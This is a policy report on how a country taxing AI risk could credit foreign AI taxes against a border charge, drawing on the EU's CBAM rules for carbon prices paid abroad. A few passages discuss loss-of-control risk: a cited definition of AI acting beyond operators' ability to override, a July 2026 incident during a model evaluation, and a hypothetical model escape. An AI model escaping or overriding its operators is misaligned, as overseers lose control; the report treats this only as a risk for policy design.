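# Crediting foreign AI safety taxes and rules against a border charge on AI services

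## What is the border charge, and why would a country reduce it for foreign rules?

A border charge on AI services is a levy that a country would collect when foreign firms sell AI services to its residents. It would accompany a domestic tax on the risks of advanced AI (an AI risk tax) and make foreign suppliers pay what domestic suppliers already pay. The closest working model is the EU's charge on importers of steel, cement and a few other goods for the carbon dioxide that the producers emitted. The country that levies the charge (the importing country) could reduce it for a supplier whose home country (the exporting country) already taxes or regulates the same risk. This reduction is called a credit. As far as public sources show, no country had a border charge on AI risk by December 2026, so arguments about credits rest on economic reasoning and on experience with carbon and other taxes.

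### Taxing harm to other people

An external harm is a cost that an activity puts on people who take no part in it and get no compensation. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, trace the idea of taxing such harms to the economist Arthur Pigou, who used industrial smoke as an example in 1920. A factory owner pays for coal and wages but not for the neighbours' dirty air, so the goods sell too cheaply and the factory makes too many of them. A corrective tax, or Pigouvian tax, adds the missing cost to the price. Its rate should equal the marginal external harm, the expected harm that one more unit of the activity does to others.

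The expected harm from a risk is the probability of the damage multiplied by its size. Suppose, with invented figures, that each additional €1 million of AI sales raises the chance of a certain accident by one in a million, and that the accident would cost outsiders €40 billion. The expected harm is €40 billion × 0.000001 = €40,000, which is 4% of the extra sales, so the right tax rate is 4%. The inputs are very uncertain, however. If the true probability is ten times smaller, the rate should be 0.4%, and frontier AI has no long accident record to show which probability is right. Faivre and Cen accept that governments often cannot estimate an external cost well, but say that a government can set the rate deliberately low and still collect useful revenue. This is sensible, but a rate set too low corrects only part of the external cost.

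Eyal-Cohen and Arbel argue in *Racing to Safety* that AI development fits Pigou's pattern. They say that AI developers keep the rewards of powerful systems while the public bears the gravest risks, including malicious use and loss of human control, and that developers spend tens to hundreds of times more on making systems powerful than on making them safe.

Since nobody can meter expected harm directly, a government has to tax something that stands in for it. This is the tax base, and there are four main candidates:

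- Computing power: the developer pays for each unit of calculation that it uses to train or run a model.
- Tokens: the provider pays according to the small units of text that its models read and write, which it already counts for billing.
- Revenue: the supplier pays a percentage of what it earns from AI services.
- Measured risk: the charge rises or falls with the result of an independent safety evaluation.

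Each base tracks harm imperfectly. The National Law Review points out that a less efficient model uses far more tokens for the same task, so a token tax would depend heavily on which model a business used. A charge on revenue would be easy to audit, but careful and careless developers with equal sales would owe the same amount. The closest published idea to a charge on measured risk is the permit system proposed in Christoph (2026), *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*. A regulator would cap the computing power available for high-stakes training runs and require developers to obtain permits for their share. An independent evaluation would then raise or lower the number of permits each developer needs. Christoph concedes that "compute is not harm" and adjusts for evaluated risk to narrow the gap.

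### Leakage, and what a charge at the border can do about it

If only one country taxes AI risk, activity or risk may move to places that tax or regulate it less, a problem known in carbon pricing as leakage. Moore (2026), in *Policy Design Issues for Border Carbon Adjustments*, describes two harms of carbon leakage besides the environmental one: domestic producers lose business, and politicians who foresee this may never price emissions. A similar concern already affects AI policy in the United States. According to Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, the usual regulatory tools are largely unavailable there because people see them as holding back only American firms. They propose tax credits for safety research instead. These credits give developers no reason to leave, but they don't put a price on the risk that remains.

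With AI, leakage could do more harm than the loss of business. The effects of some accidents would cross borders, so a country whose developers moved away might face the same danger as before, with less revenue and less influence over the people running the models.

The amount of leakage depends on the tax base. Critics say that a tax on AI providers subsidises foreign inference (running a trained model). *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) tests this objection in an economic model by moving AI computing from fully domestic to mostly offshore. Revenue from a levy on the AI value that arises in the customer's country stays the same, whereas revenue from a tax on the provider or the servers can fall. This result follows almost directly from how the model defines the two tax bases, and it is not evidence of how real firms would behave. It does show that the objection applies mainly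 to taxes based on the provider's location. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of token taxes, also argues that a company gains nothing by moving its data centre if the tax applies where the user is billed.

A border charge applies that principle to foreign sellers. Most rich countries already do this with value-added tax. Brookings' *How Congress can turn tariff lemons into lemonade* explains that they tax imported goods and services and refund the tax on exports. An exported product therefore bears value-added tax only in the customer's country, so nobody needs a credit for the foreign tax.

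A country that taxes AI risk probably would not refund the tax on exported services, because a dangerous model on its soil endangers its own residents whoever the customer is. The importing country's border charge would then tax the same service a second time, and a credit would reduce that second charge.

The border charge covers only sales into the importing country, so a developer that moves abroad still escapes the tax on everything it sells elsewhere. The charge also needs a matching domestic tax. The Cato Institute's *Are Carbon Border Adjustments Dream Climate Policy or Protectionist Nightmare* calls a charge on imports a protectionist tariff if it exceeds the domestic tax or if there is no domestic tax. The paper is about carbon, but the same test applies to AI.

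### What governments have proposed

Legislators took up AI taxes in 2026, mostly in the United States and mostly because of jobs. In May, Bloomberg Tax's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* reported that nobody had formally introduced AI tax legislation in Congress. By August there was a bill, the AI Tax and Work Protection Act. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) describes a tax on large AI companies, based on the value of the tokens they sell or on their AI revenue, that would fund public employment. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives the starting rates as 2% of token value or 3% of revenue, whichever yields more, while unemployment is 5% or less. The rates go up as unemployment rises. That is a reasonable design for a jobs fund, but the rates don't depend on how dangerous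 a model is.

Other proposals are further from a risk tax. Senator Bernie Sanders' bill would levy a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and give the public a stake in them through shares. His office's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* describes the levy as an excise tax on "systemically important AI activity", which sounds like a charge for risk, but its purpose is public ownership. Senator Ron Wyden has proposed a new excise tax and less favourable tax treatment for data centres, and Senator Elizabeth Warren wants a tax that depends partly on the energy data centres use. Faivre and Cen report that Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. ITEP, a US tax research group, lists taxing AI's specific harms as one of three broad options open to Congress, but none of the bills described here would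 tax safety risk.

The international argument is about which countries may tax the income. Pinner (2026) reported in August that some governments want AI covered in a protocol on cross-border services, part of a proposed United Nations convention on tax cooperation. Hebous, Crowley and colleagues (2026) explain in *Taxing Cross-Border Services* that existing rules give countries no right to tax certain income that highly digital businesses earn from their residents. The Tax Foundation criticises both a proposal from the UN convention and Europe's digital services taxes as discriminatory towards cross-border services. An AI border charge would very likely meet the same criticism, even though its aim would be different.

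Two US measures, one in force and one threatened, are closer to a border charge, but neither covers AI services. Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes a 25% tariff, in place since January, on imports of certain advanced chips that are not for the US technology supply chain. The Straits Times article *Trump says he plans to penalise US tech companies* reports that on 20 November President Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on US companies that build AI data centres abroad, but gave no details and had not yet told his own officials.

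None of this material includes a border charge on AI risk. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), the broadest catalogue, lists a chip tariff or export fee and a digital services tax, but no charge on foreign AI services for their risk. It covers only American options, and an unpublished finance ministry draft could have been missed. Still, it seems safe to say that no such charge is in force or has been widely discussed in public.

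### The case for a credit, with an example

In this example with invented figures, an importing country taxes revenue from frontier AI services at 4% and sets its border charge at the same rate. Frontier AI services run on general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time. A foreign developer that sells €500 million of these services in the importing country in a year owes €500 million × 0.04 = €20 million before any credit. If the exporting country also taxes those sales at 4%, the developer pays €40 million in total without a credit, while a competitor based in the importing country with equal sales pays €20 million.

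The most obvious complaint is that two governments have charged for the same harm. If the expected harm is 4% of sales, a total charge of 8% is too high and prevents worthwhile sales. Suppose a service costs €100 to supply, causes €4 of expected harm to outsiders and is worth €106 to a customer. The sale would produce a net gain of €2. A single €4 charge brings the price to €104, which the customer will pay, but a second raises it to €108, so the customer doesn't buy and the gain is lost.

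This argument depends on the two taxes covering the same harm, which is much more doubtful for AI than for carbon. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the same atmosphere wherever it is emitted, but AI harms vary by place. When criminals use a model for fraud, the damage falls where the victims live, and the exporting government may have ignored foreign victims when it set its tax rate. A foreign tax on the Casar pattern would address job losses, which are a different harm. Where the harms differ, it is correct to charge for both, and a full credit would leave the risk to the importing country's residents untaxed.

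A credit also gives other governments a reason to introduce their own AI risk tax. If the importing country credits the foreign tax in full, the developer's bill stays at €20 million and the money goes to the exporting country's treasury. If it gives no credit, an exporting government that introduces the tax doubles its own developer's bill on these sales, from €20 million to €40 million. The importing country would then be penalising governments for following its example. The chance to keep the revenue at home can be a strong incentive. *A voluntary export fee (VEF) on pollution* (Patnaik, Wiley and Schrag, 2026) estimates that American businesses risk losing hundreds of millions of dollars a year to the EU's carbon charge, and proposes an American fee on exports so that the money supports clean manufacturing in the United States.

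Their proposal also illustrates the main objection. A fee on exports alone raises money without pricing the pollution from goods that stay in the country. An exporting government could likewise tax only its AI exports. The developer would still pay the right price on its sales to the importing country, but that country would give up €20 million of revenue without the tax reaching any of the developer's other sales. The importing country could guard against this by tying relief to the exporting government's wider policy. Moore notes that three carbon bills in the US Congress make exceptions for countries that enter agreements to reduce emissions.

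Another reason for the credit is equal treatment of suppliers, which matters most for trade law. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) generally must not charge imports differently from equivalent domestic products, as Moore explains. A credit removes the understandable grievance of a developer that pays €40 million while a competitor pays €20 million.

But WTO members must also generally not discriminate between exporting countries, which a credit makes difficult. Two identical services would face different charges at the border, nothing for one and €20 million for the other, because of where their developers are based. The importing country can reply that both developers pay €20 million once payments to both governments are counted. That reply seems economically sound, but it may not satisfy the countries that receive no credit. The EU already gives a discount for carbon prices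 paid abroad, and Chinese representatives have still called its system a "carbon tariff" that breaks WTO rules. Exporters in South America have complained that much of the information the EU requires is hard to obtain and would need expensive investment. The law is also uncertain, since Moore's account concerns rules that deal mainly with physical goods, and AI services are not goods.

The choice among these arguments affects what a country would credit. If the aim is equal payment, a developer would get credit only for taxes it has paid, and none for obeying a strict foreign safety standard. Such a standard is a binding rule that demands precautions without charging for the risk that remains. If the aim is a charge that matches the harm, complying with the standard may deserve some credit, because a developer that takes real precautions does less expected harm per euro of sales. Christoph's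 permit scheme is closer to the second aim. A developer with stronger safeguards would need fewer permits, and participating countries could agree to accept one another's safety audits.

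## How does the EU credit carbon prices paid abroad?

The EU reduces its carbon charge on imports, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), when the producer has already paid a carbon price in another country. It gives no credit for complying with regulation that puts no price on emissions. The European Commission signed the detailed rules, Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/2498, on 5 November 2026 and published them on 16 November. Báo Mới's *EU ban hành quy định về khấu trừ giá carbon đã trả* (2026), a Vietnamese news item relaying a summary from Vietnam's trade office in Brussels, reports that the rules apply from 1 January 2026. They therefore cover the whole first year of the charge, although exporters spent most of that year without them. In April, iGDP's *EU Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism CBAM Policy Progress and Prospects* (2026), a report from a Chinese research institute,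 listed the missing deduction rules among the gaps that made CBAM costs hard to forecast. A country planning an AI border charge could avoid this uncertainty by publishing its credit rules before the charge starts.

### The charge before any deduction

CBAM applies to iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen. The importer must surrender one certificate for each tonne of carbon dioxide the producer released in making the goods (the embedded emissions). Importers who bring in no more than 50 tonnes a year of the first four groups of goods are exempt.

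The price of a certificate follows the EU Emissions Trading System, the market in which European firms buy allowances to emit. The Commission calculates it as an average across every auction held under that system, according to Europalov, a Norwegian database of EU law. *EU CBAM certificate price rises to €82.32 for Q3 2026* (2026), from the steel news service SteelOrbis, reports prices of €75.36 for the first quarter of 2026, €75.28 for the second and €82.32 for the third. The fourth-quarter price is due on 4 January 2027, and from then on the Commission will publish a price every week.

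Importers currently owe fewer certificates than the emissions embedded in their goods would require, because the EU still gives its own producers some free allowances and reduces importers' obligation to match. Europalov's *EUs karbongrensejusteringsmekanisme* (2025) covers the separate regulation that sets out this adjustment. CBAM is meant to replace the free allowances over time, so the adjustment should shrink and importers' bills should grow. A deduction for carbon prices paid abroad will then be worth more to them.

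### Which foreign schemes qualify

SteelOrbis reports that the final act accepts carbon taxes, levies and fees, as well as payments under two kinds of trading scheme. In an emissions trading system, a firm must hold a tradable allowance for each tonne it emits. In a baseline-and-credit system, a firm that emits more than a set baseline must buy credits from firms that emitted less. Any scheme must place a binding obligation on producers.

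The draft of May 2026 set only general criteria. According to Fastmarkets' *EU draft lays down rules on how prices paid abroad affect CBAM*, the price had to come from a binding mechanism that imposed obligations on all operators in a sector without discrimination. The final act also has an annex listing schemes that the Commission recognises, including, according to SteelOrbis, those of China, India, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Türkiye. If a scheme isn't on the list, the Commission has to assess it and can add it by amending the regulation.

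The list helps exporters, who would otherwise ship steel for a year before learning whether their carbon tax counted. It's less helpful to a country with a new scheme, which has to wait for the list to be amended. Many countries could be waiting. According to a Commission report of December 2025, available on IPEX, some 80 carbon pricing instruments in 95 jurisdictions cover about 28% of global emissions. A list also makes recognition a decision about a named country, which probably invites more lobbying than a general test would.

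China is the most striking entry on the list because it has objected to CBAM. But recognition may save Chinese exporters little money. Caixin's *中国碳市场获欧盟“碳关税”认可 但免费配额不计入抵扣* (2026), an article in the Chinese business press, reports that free allowances earn no deduction. Only what a company spends on buying allowances can count. A Chinese steel plant that received all its allowances free would get no deduction, just as if China had no carbon market.

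The foreign price must also apply to the emissions from everything a plant produces, wherever the goods are sold. This rules out a tax on exports alone, a danger discussed in section 1. The proposed American export fee would apparently not qualify, both because it covers only exports and because it is voluntary. A similar rule for AI would exclude a risk tax that applied only to exported services.

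The all-destinations rule weakens the incentive to adopt a carbon price. If a country sells 5% of its steel to the EU, its government can keep the CBAM revenue on that 5% only by imposing the carbon price on the other 95% as well, and it may decide that the revenue isn't worth the trouble. This loss seems acceptable, because a carbon price on exports alone would have shifted revenue from the EU to the exporting country and done little to reduce emissions.

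### Finding the price effectively paid

The deduction depends on the carbon price "effectively paid", which is what the producer has paid after compensation. The calculation starts with a price per tonne of carbon dioxide, which for a tax is the rate. For an emissions trading system, the draft used the average auction price of allowances during the reporting period. If that was unavailable, it used recognised prices from the secondary market, where firms trade allowances with each other, or the operator's actual compliance costs. The operator also had to show that it had surrendered allowances or had validly bought them.

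An average price is easy to check, but it can differ from what a particular plant spent. If auctions averaged €10 per tonne, a plant that bought its allowances at €8 would be credited with €2 per tonne that it never paid, while one that bought at €12 would be credited with €2 too little. According to SteelOrbis' account of the final act, the evidence that operators must supply includes payment records and allowance transactions. Actual spending therefore matters, but an average may still set the price for many plants.

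The operator must then subtract free allowances, exemptions, reduced tax rates, refunds and any other compensation from the carbon price paid abroad. The Commission publishes annual exchange rates for converting the result into euros.

The remaining amount must also relate to the emissions embedded in the imported goods. Foreign schemes don't always cover the same gases or the same parts of a factory as CBAM does, and the draft took account of this. Suppose a plant pays a carbon tax on its furnaces and delivery lorries, but CBAM counts only the furnaces. The tax on the lorries should then earn no deduction, because the EU isn't charging for those emissions.

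Economists could fairly object to the subtraction of free allowances. A plant can sell allowances it doesn't need. At an allowance price of €10, it therefore has a €10 incentive to cut each tonne of emissions, whether it bought its allowances or got them free. This holds as long as cutting emissions doesn't reduce the number of free allowances it gets later. On this view, the EU recognises only a small part of what the foreign scheme does for the climate.

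The reply is that CBAM is meant to equalise costs as well as incentives. A plant that faces a carbon price of €10 per tonne of carbon dioxide but receives 90% of its allowances free pays only €1 per tonne on average. It can sell its steel for less than a competitor that paid for every tonne. If the EU credited the full €10, the plant would keep that advantage when it exported to the EU. The reply seems convincing for a charge intended to prevent leakage, but it would be weaker for one intended mainly to reward good policy abroad.

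### From euros to certificates

The draft converts the payment into certificates with a short formula:

reduction in certificates = (effective price per tonne of good ÷ reference certificate price) × quantity of the good in tonnes

The effective price here is in euros per tonne of steel, and the certificate price is in euros per tonne of carbon dioxide. Dividing the effective price by the certificate price gives the tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel that the foreign payment would cover at EU prices. SteelOrbis reports that the final act uses the same conversion, with the annual average certificate price as the reference price.

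In a hypothetical case, an importer brings in 1,000 tonnes of steel from a plant that released 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each tonne of steel. Before any deduction or adjustment, the importer owes 2,000 certificates, which cost €160,000 at a reference price of €80 each.

The exporting country has a carbon price of €10 per tonne and gives the plant free allowances for 90% of its emissions. The plant therefore pays for 200 of the 2,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, which comes to €2,000, or €2 per tonne of steel. The formula gives (€2 ÷ €80) × 1,000 = 25 certificates, so the importer still owes 1,975.

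The size of the reduction depends heavily on the compensation, as these variants of the same invented case show:

| Situation at the foreign plant | Paid per tonne of steel | Reduction in certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon price of €10, no free allowances | €20 | 250 |
| Carbon price of €10, 90% free allowances | €2 | 25 |
| The same, and the government refunds half the payment | €1 | 12.5 |
| Carbon price of €80, no free allowances | €160 | 2,000 |

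In the last row, the foreign price equals the EU price, so the importer owes nothing. A foreign price above €80 would presumably bring no further benefit, since the importer can't surrender fewer than zero certificates.

The formula takes one euro off the charge for each euro paid abroad. The 25 certificates it removes are worth 25 × €80 = €2,000, the amount the plant paid. If the reference price rose to €100, the same payment would remove only 20 certificates, but they would still be worth €2,000.

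The saving won't exactly match the foreign payment, because the certificate price changes during the year and the formula uses an annual average. The simple average of the first three quarterly prices of 2026 is €77.65. At that reference price, a foreign payment of €2,000 reduces the number of certificates owed by about 25.8. This saves the importer about €2,120 on steel that arrived in the third quarter, when certificates cost €82.32, and about €1,940 on steel that arrived in the second quarter. The actual reference price for 2026 will depend on the fourth-quarter price and on how the Commission calculates the average. These differences are small compared with the effect of free allowances.

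The EU's own free allowances reduce the importer's bill much more than the foreign deduction does. Suppose the EU's adjustment for them removed 1,500 of the 2,000 certificates in the steel example. The importer would owe 500 before the foreign deduction, and the deduction of 25 certificates would be 5% of the bill instead of 1.25%.

The adjustment also strengthens the case for subtracting foreign free allowances. Suppose the EU and the exporting country both charge €80 a tonne and give steel plants 90% of their allowances free. After the EU's adjustment, the importer owes 200 certificates. The foreign plant has paid for 200 tonnes of carbon dioxide, or €16,000, which reduces the number owed by 200. The importer therefore owes nothing, which is right because the foreign plant and its EU counterpart have borne the same cost. If the EU ignored the foreign free allowances, it would grant a reduction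 of 2,000 certificates to an importer that owed only 200.

CBAM counts emissions from precursors, the input materials whose production also released carbon dioxide. Producers may have paid carbon prices on these emissions in other countries, and the rules let the importer add up the payments. Suppose one country made the iron and released 1.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of finished steel, at an effective price of €4 per tonne of carbon dioxide. A second country turned the iron into steel and released another 0.5 tonnes, at an effective price of €20. The total is (1.5 × €4) + (0.5 × €20) = €16 per tonne of steel, so 1,000 tonnes of steel earn a reduction of 200 certificates. Each price applies only to the emissions it covered. Adding the two rates and applying €24 to all 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide would give €48 per tonne of steel, three times what the producers paid.

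This crediting works because engineers can measure how much carbon dioxide a plant released and divide it among the tonnes of steel it made. A tax on a whole AI model would need another way to work out how much of the payment to assign to the services sold in one country.

### Default prices and certified payments

Importers can avoid part of the calculation by using default carbon prices, which the Commission will publish, instead of evidence of what a particular plant paid. An importer who declares a plant's actual emissions may use either a certified price or the default, but one who relies on the EU's default emissions figures must use the default price. This restriction makes sense because, without actual emissions data, it would be hard to show that a plant's payment covered the emissions being declared.

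Because importers with actual data can choose between the certified price and the default, the EU can credit more than plants paid. Suppose the default is €2 per tonne of carbon dioxide, and two plants in the same country paid effective prices of €1 and €3. The plant that paid €3 will get a certificate, and the plant that paid €1 will use the default. The EU would then credit €2.50 on average, although the plants paid an average of €2. To avoid crediting too much, the Commission has to set defaults below what a typical plant pays, and careful but small exporters may then lose money they are due.

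To claim an actual price, the operator of the foreign plant fills in a report on the Commission's electronic template. It attaches emissions verification documents, records of its payments and allowance transactions, and information on any rebates. A certifier that meets accreditation and independence requirements then checks whether the operator paid the declared costs and calculated them correctly. The certifier must give "reasonable assurance", an auditing term for high but not absolute confidence.

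Too few people may be qualified to certify carbon prices at first. iGDP's report had already warned of delays and insufficient resources in verifying emissions. The final act therefore lets accredited CBAM emissions verifiers certify carbon prices for the 2026 and 2027 reporting periods. After 30 September 2028, they need specific accreditation. Certifiers must issue their reports through the CBAM registry from 1 February 2027, a month later than in the draft. More certifiers may eventually become available, because a 2026 text from the Council of the EU on amending CBAM provides for agreements under which the EU and other countries would recognise each other's accreditation bodies.

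At low carbon prices, certification could cost more than it saves. The plant in the steel example would save its customer €2,000, which might not pay for an audit. If the same plant shipped 200,000 tonnes on the same terms, the saving would be €400,000, which would easily justify the audit. Proving an actual price is therefore mainly useful to large exporters and to those in countries with substantial carbon prices. The importer receives the deduction while the foreign plant does the paperwork, so the two have to settle in their contract who gets the benefit.

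### International carbon credits

The EU is more lenient about carbon credits at the border than at home. A carbon credit, which is unrelated to a credit against a border charge, certifies that a project such as a forest or a methane capture plant has removed or avoided one tonne of carbon dioxide. Some foreign carbon schemes let firms buy these credits and use them in place of allowances. The final act allows certain carbon credits to count towards the price paid, subject to eligibility rules and price limits. International credits issued under Article 6 of the Paris Agreement can cover at most 10% of the emissions reported under the foreign scheme, the same cap as in the draft.

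European firms can't use international credits to comply with the EU's carbon market. Mondaq's *International Carbon Credits Under The Proposed EU ETS Revision And CBAM Implementing* (2026) explains that they could use them, within limits, from 2008 to 2020, and that the credits covered roughly 1.6 billion tonnes. That experience made European institutions sceptical. Critics say the credits divert money from cutting emissions directly, and that poor verification can let two parties claim the same reduction. In July 2026 the Commission proposed that it be allowed to buy up to 260 million international credits, but firms would still be unable to use them for compliance.

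The exception for foreign producers is justified if the deduction exists to stop them paying twice, because a credit they had to buy is a cost like any other. If the deduction exists to recognise a real reduction in harm, doubtful credits should not be deducted. The first purpose fits the rest of the regulation better. Doubtful credits are also less of a danger than they seem, because the EU deducts only the price paid. A credit bought for €5 takes only €5 off the bill, even though the foreign scheme accepts it for a whole tonne of carbon dioxide.

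The limits on price are still needed because, without them, a steelmaker could buy credits from a sister company at €80 when outsiders pay €5. The inflated price would cost the group as a whole nothing, and the importer's bill would fall by the full €80.

The 10% cap on international credits may be a weaker limit for plants that receive free allowances. In the steel example, the foreign scheme covers 2,000 tonnes, so the plant could use international credits for 200 tonnes. Its free allowances leave only 200 tonnes to pay for, so it could meet its whole obligation with international credits.

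### Countries that need no deduction

A few countries are exempt from CBAM, so their producers don't have to calculate a deduction. Under the CBAM Regulation, a country qualifies if the EU's carbon market applies there or if an agreement fully links its own market to the EU's, as Switzerland's does. The country must also charge the carbon price on the goods' embedded emissions, without rebates beyond those the EU's own market allows. The EU assesses rebates once for the whole country, so exporters don't have to prove what they paid on each shipment.

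The United Kingdom is an example of the difference between the exemption and the deduction. Its scheme is on the list of recognised carbon prices, so British exporters can deduct what they have effectively paid from the charge. The exemption would apply only if the UK and EU carbon markets were fully linked.

The Brussels Times' *Iceland, Norway align with EU’s carbon border policy, expanding impact zone* (2026) reports that goods from Norway and Iceland already enter the EU without CBAM charges. From 1 January 2027, the two countries will also apply CBAM to goods arriving from elsewhere. According to SteelOrbis' *EU to extend CBAM to Norway and Iceland from January 2027* (2026), they will then form a single CBAM area with the EU, with one 50-tonne threshold and mutual recognition of importers' authorisations. Liechtenstein will stay outside it. This is the closest the EU comes to fully trusting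 another country's carbon policy, and it depends on shared rules and a shared market, which very few trading partners have or want.

### The dispute over what should count

The Commission's consultation on the draft drew 158 responses, and respondents disagreed about what should count as a carbon price. The campaign group Carbon Market Watch, in its response *Carbon border adjustment mechanism (CBAM)* (2026), calls the deduction rules the missing piece that could make CBAM part of the EU's climate diplomacy. The group agrees that CBAM has already increased demand for carbon pricing, but its main concern is whether other countries will adopt strict schemes with real environmental value or schemes that merely qualify for the deduction.

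The final act guards against the second outcome mostly through the size of the deduction. A weak scheme can be listed if it is binding and applies to all destinations, but it earns only a small deduction because its producers pay little. This is sensible because the Commission doesn't need to judge whether a foreign government's climate policy is good enough overall. It does need reliable information about compensation, which governments can give an industry in many ways. A refund of the carbon tax is easy to find, but cheap electricity or a grant for a new furnace is harder to classify, and a certifier who sees only one plant's accounts may not know why the government provided it.

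Exporting countries may see this calculation as unfair. Governments often give free allowances when a carbon market is new, to protect their industries while firms adjust, as the EU itself did for years. A country that does this now has its scheme recognized but gets almost no reduction in the charge. The EU can reply that a separate adjustment lowers the charge to reflect its own remaining free allowances, so the calculation accounts for both sides' compensation. That answers the complaint about unequal costs, but it doesn't help a government that has to persuade its steelmakers to accept a carbon price and has little to offer them in return during the first years.

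These choices may not last long. SteelOrbis says the Commission must review the regulation by 2027 at the latest, while Báo Mới says a review that could lead to amendments will happen in 2027 at the earliest. If Báo Mới is right, exporters could face the current default prices and limits on carbon credits for several years.

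## How much credit should a foreign AI risk tax earn?

The EU's carbon rules begin with what a producer paid, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever a plant releases it. But a country that wants to credit a foreign AI tax must first determine whether that tax and its own border charge cover the same harm. If they do, the country must then work out how much of the tax belongs to the services its residents buy, since a developer may pay a single tax on a model it sells worldwide.

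### Matching the tax to the harm

Many AI harms happen where people use the service. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, describes a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on a freely available American model and gives its users wrong health information. The harm is likely to grow as more people use the chatbot, and most of it occurs in the market where the company sells the chatbot.

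Other harms could reach people who never used the model. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), a study of how wars between smaller powers affect the dangers of AI, uses "loss of control" for cases in which an AI system acts with great autonomy towards aims that its operators can't reliably predict, limit or override. Its recent examples include a July 2026 security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident arose while OpenAI was evaluating a model and didn't depend on anyone buying an AI service.

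Faivre and Cen would tax harm close to the customer when it grows with use, and close to the developer when it arises in production and is hard to undo. A tax on training therefore suits the risk of losing control of an AI. It makes a large training run more expensive before the dangerous model exists, so some developers will train a smaller model or none.

The same tax does little about misuse. A developer that has paid a hypothetical €36 million in tax on a training run owes no more when it takes on another customer, so the tax gives it no reason to turn away a customer who looks like a fraudster or to spend more on checking. A training tax may lead to fewer models and so to somewhat less misuse, but that effect seems too indirect to deserve credit. The importing country should therefore credit a foreign training tax against the part of its charge that covers loss of control, but not against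 the part that covers misuse.

A foreign training tax may target loss of control better than the border charge does. The border charge applies only when the developer sells something, and a developer could lose control of a model during testing, before it has sold anything. This is a reason for a fairly generous credit.

For a credit to be justified, the two taxes must also cover the same victims. Suppose a model's escape has an expected cost of €100 million worldwide, including €10 million for residents of the exporting country and €15 million for residents of the importing country. If each government charges only for harm to its own residents, the developer pays €25 million for €100 million of expected harm. No harm is charged twice, and a credit would increase the shortfall. If the exporting country charges the full €100 million, its tax already covers the importing country's residents,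 so the importing country should credit its €15 million charge in full.

If a foreign government doesn't say whose losses it counted when it set its rate, the importing country could compare the combined charges with its own estimate of the worldwide harm and give credit only for the amount by which the charges exceed that estimate. The estimate would be rough, but the country needs one anyway to set its own rate.

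### Which foreign taxes pass

To earn credit, a tax must have a base that rises and falls with the harm, and its purpose must not be to pay for something else. The simplest case is an AI risk tax on every sale, including exports, at a rate that counts foreign victims. It covers the same sales as the border charge and deserves full credit. The table shows how five more common kinds of tax fare.

| Foreign tax | Credit against harm where people use the service | Credit against loss of control |
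|---|---|---|
| Profit tax | No | No |
| Digital services tax | No | No |
| Electricity tax on data centres | No | No |
| Token tax | Only if it covers exports and its rate reflects misuse | No |
| Training tax | No | Yes, for the importing country's share |

Profit taxes fail because profit has no consistent relation to danger. As Faivre and Cen note, a corporate income tax doesn't distinguish socially harmful gains from beneficial ones. A developer that spends more than it earns may owe nothing even if its model is dangerous, while a profitable translation service owes the full tax. Taxes on unusually high profits have the same problem.

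An exporting country's digital services tax would normally give the importing country nothing to credit, even though it usually takes a percentage of revenue, like the border charge in this report's example. Governments generally levy the tax on revenue from users in their own country, so it would fall on the developer's home sales and not on its exports.

The token tax that *Position* proposes has the same feature, because it applies where the provider bills the user. It would also exempt AI services that businesses buy as inputs. An exporting country that taxed every token its developers sold, including exports, would have a better claim to credit, since token counts rise with use. The match would still be loose, because the same sentence produces different numbers of tokens in different languages and with different software for splitting up text. A token tax would also earn no credit against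 loss of control because, as Faivre and Cen point out, it does not cover the training of the original model.

*Position* proposes token taxes to offset the economic damage of automation, such as lost income tax revenue. A token tax with that purpose earns no credit, for the same reason that the jobs tax in the Casar bill earns none.

Electricity taxes mostly address local problems. Faivre and Cen point to higher household bills, strained power grids and water shortages near data centres, none of which the importing country's charge covers. They also note that it is hard to separate the electricity a data centre uses for AI from the electricity it uses for other work.

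That leaves the training tax, usually a charge on computing power. Both the EU's AI Act and an executive order by President Biden used training compute as a stand-in for a model's capability and risk, as *Position* notes. This measure is crude, because if a better method halves the computing power needed to train an equally dangerous model, the tax halves and the danger stays the same. A tax on computing power can also have a purpose other than reducing risk. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) lists a tax on the number of calculations a company performs, alongside taxes on electricity and carbon emissions, as a way to penalise inefficiency. A tax with that aim might still discourage dangerous training runs, but the importing country should look at how the exporting government set the rate before granting credit.

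### A legal parallel in American tax law

American tax law already lets a company subtract foreign income taxes from its US income tax, but only if the foreign levy is an income tax by American standards, whatever the foreign government calls it. Fines and customs duties don't count. Officials judge each levy as a whole, so it qualifies either for everyone who pays it or for nobody. The eCFR's *Income, war profits, or excess profits tax paid or accrued*, part of the US government's online edition of federal regulations, contains these rules.

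Payments for a specific benefit don't count either. The regulation's example is a payment for a concession to extract government-owned oil. An AI credit would need a similar rule, because a government could collect an "AI levy" from developers and give them access to state-owned computing power in return. The levy would then be payment for a service, and the developer would be no worse off.

To qualify for the American credit, a foreign tax must let companies deduct their significant costs, which always include wages and research. In one of the regulation's examples, a 1% tax on banks' gross interest income fails because it allows no deductions. A 4% charge on AI revenue would fail for the same reason, so an American developer probably couldn't subtract the border charge from its US income tax. A profit tax is the kind most likely to qualify under the American rules, which credit foreign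 taxes on income. It should earn nothing against an AI border charge, which would credit foreign taxes aimed at the same harm.

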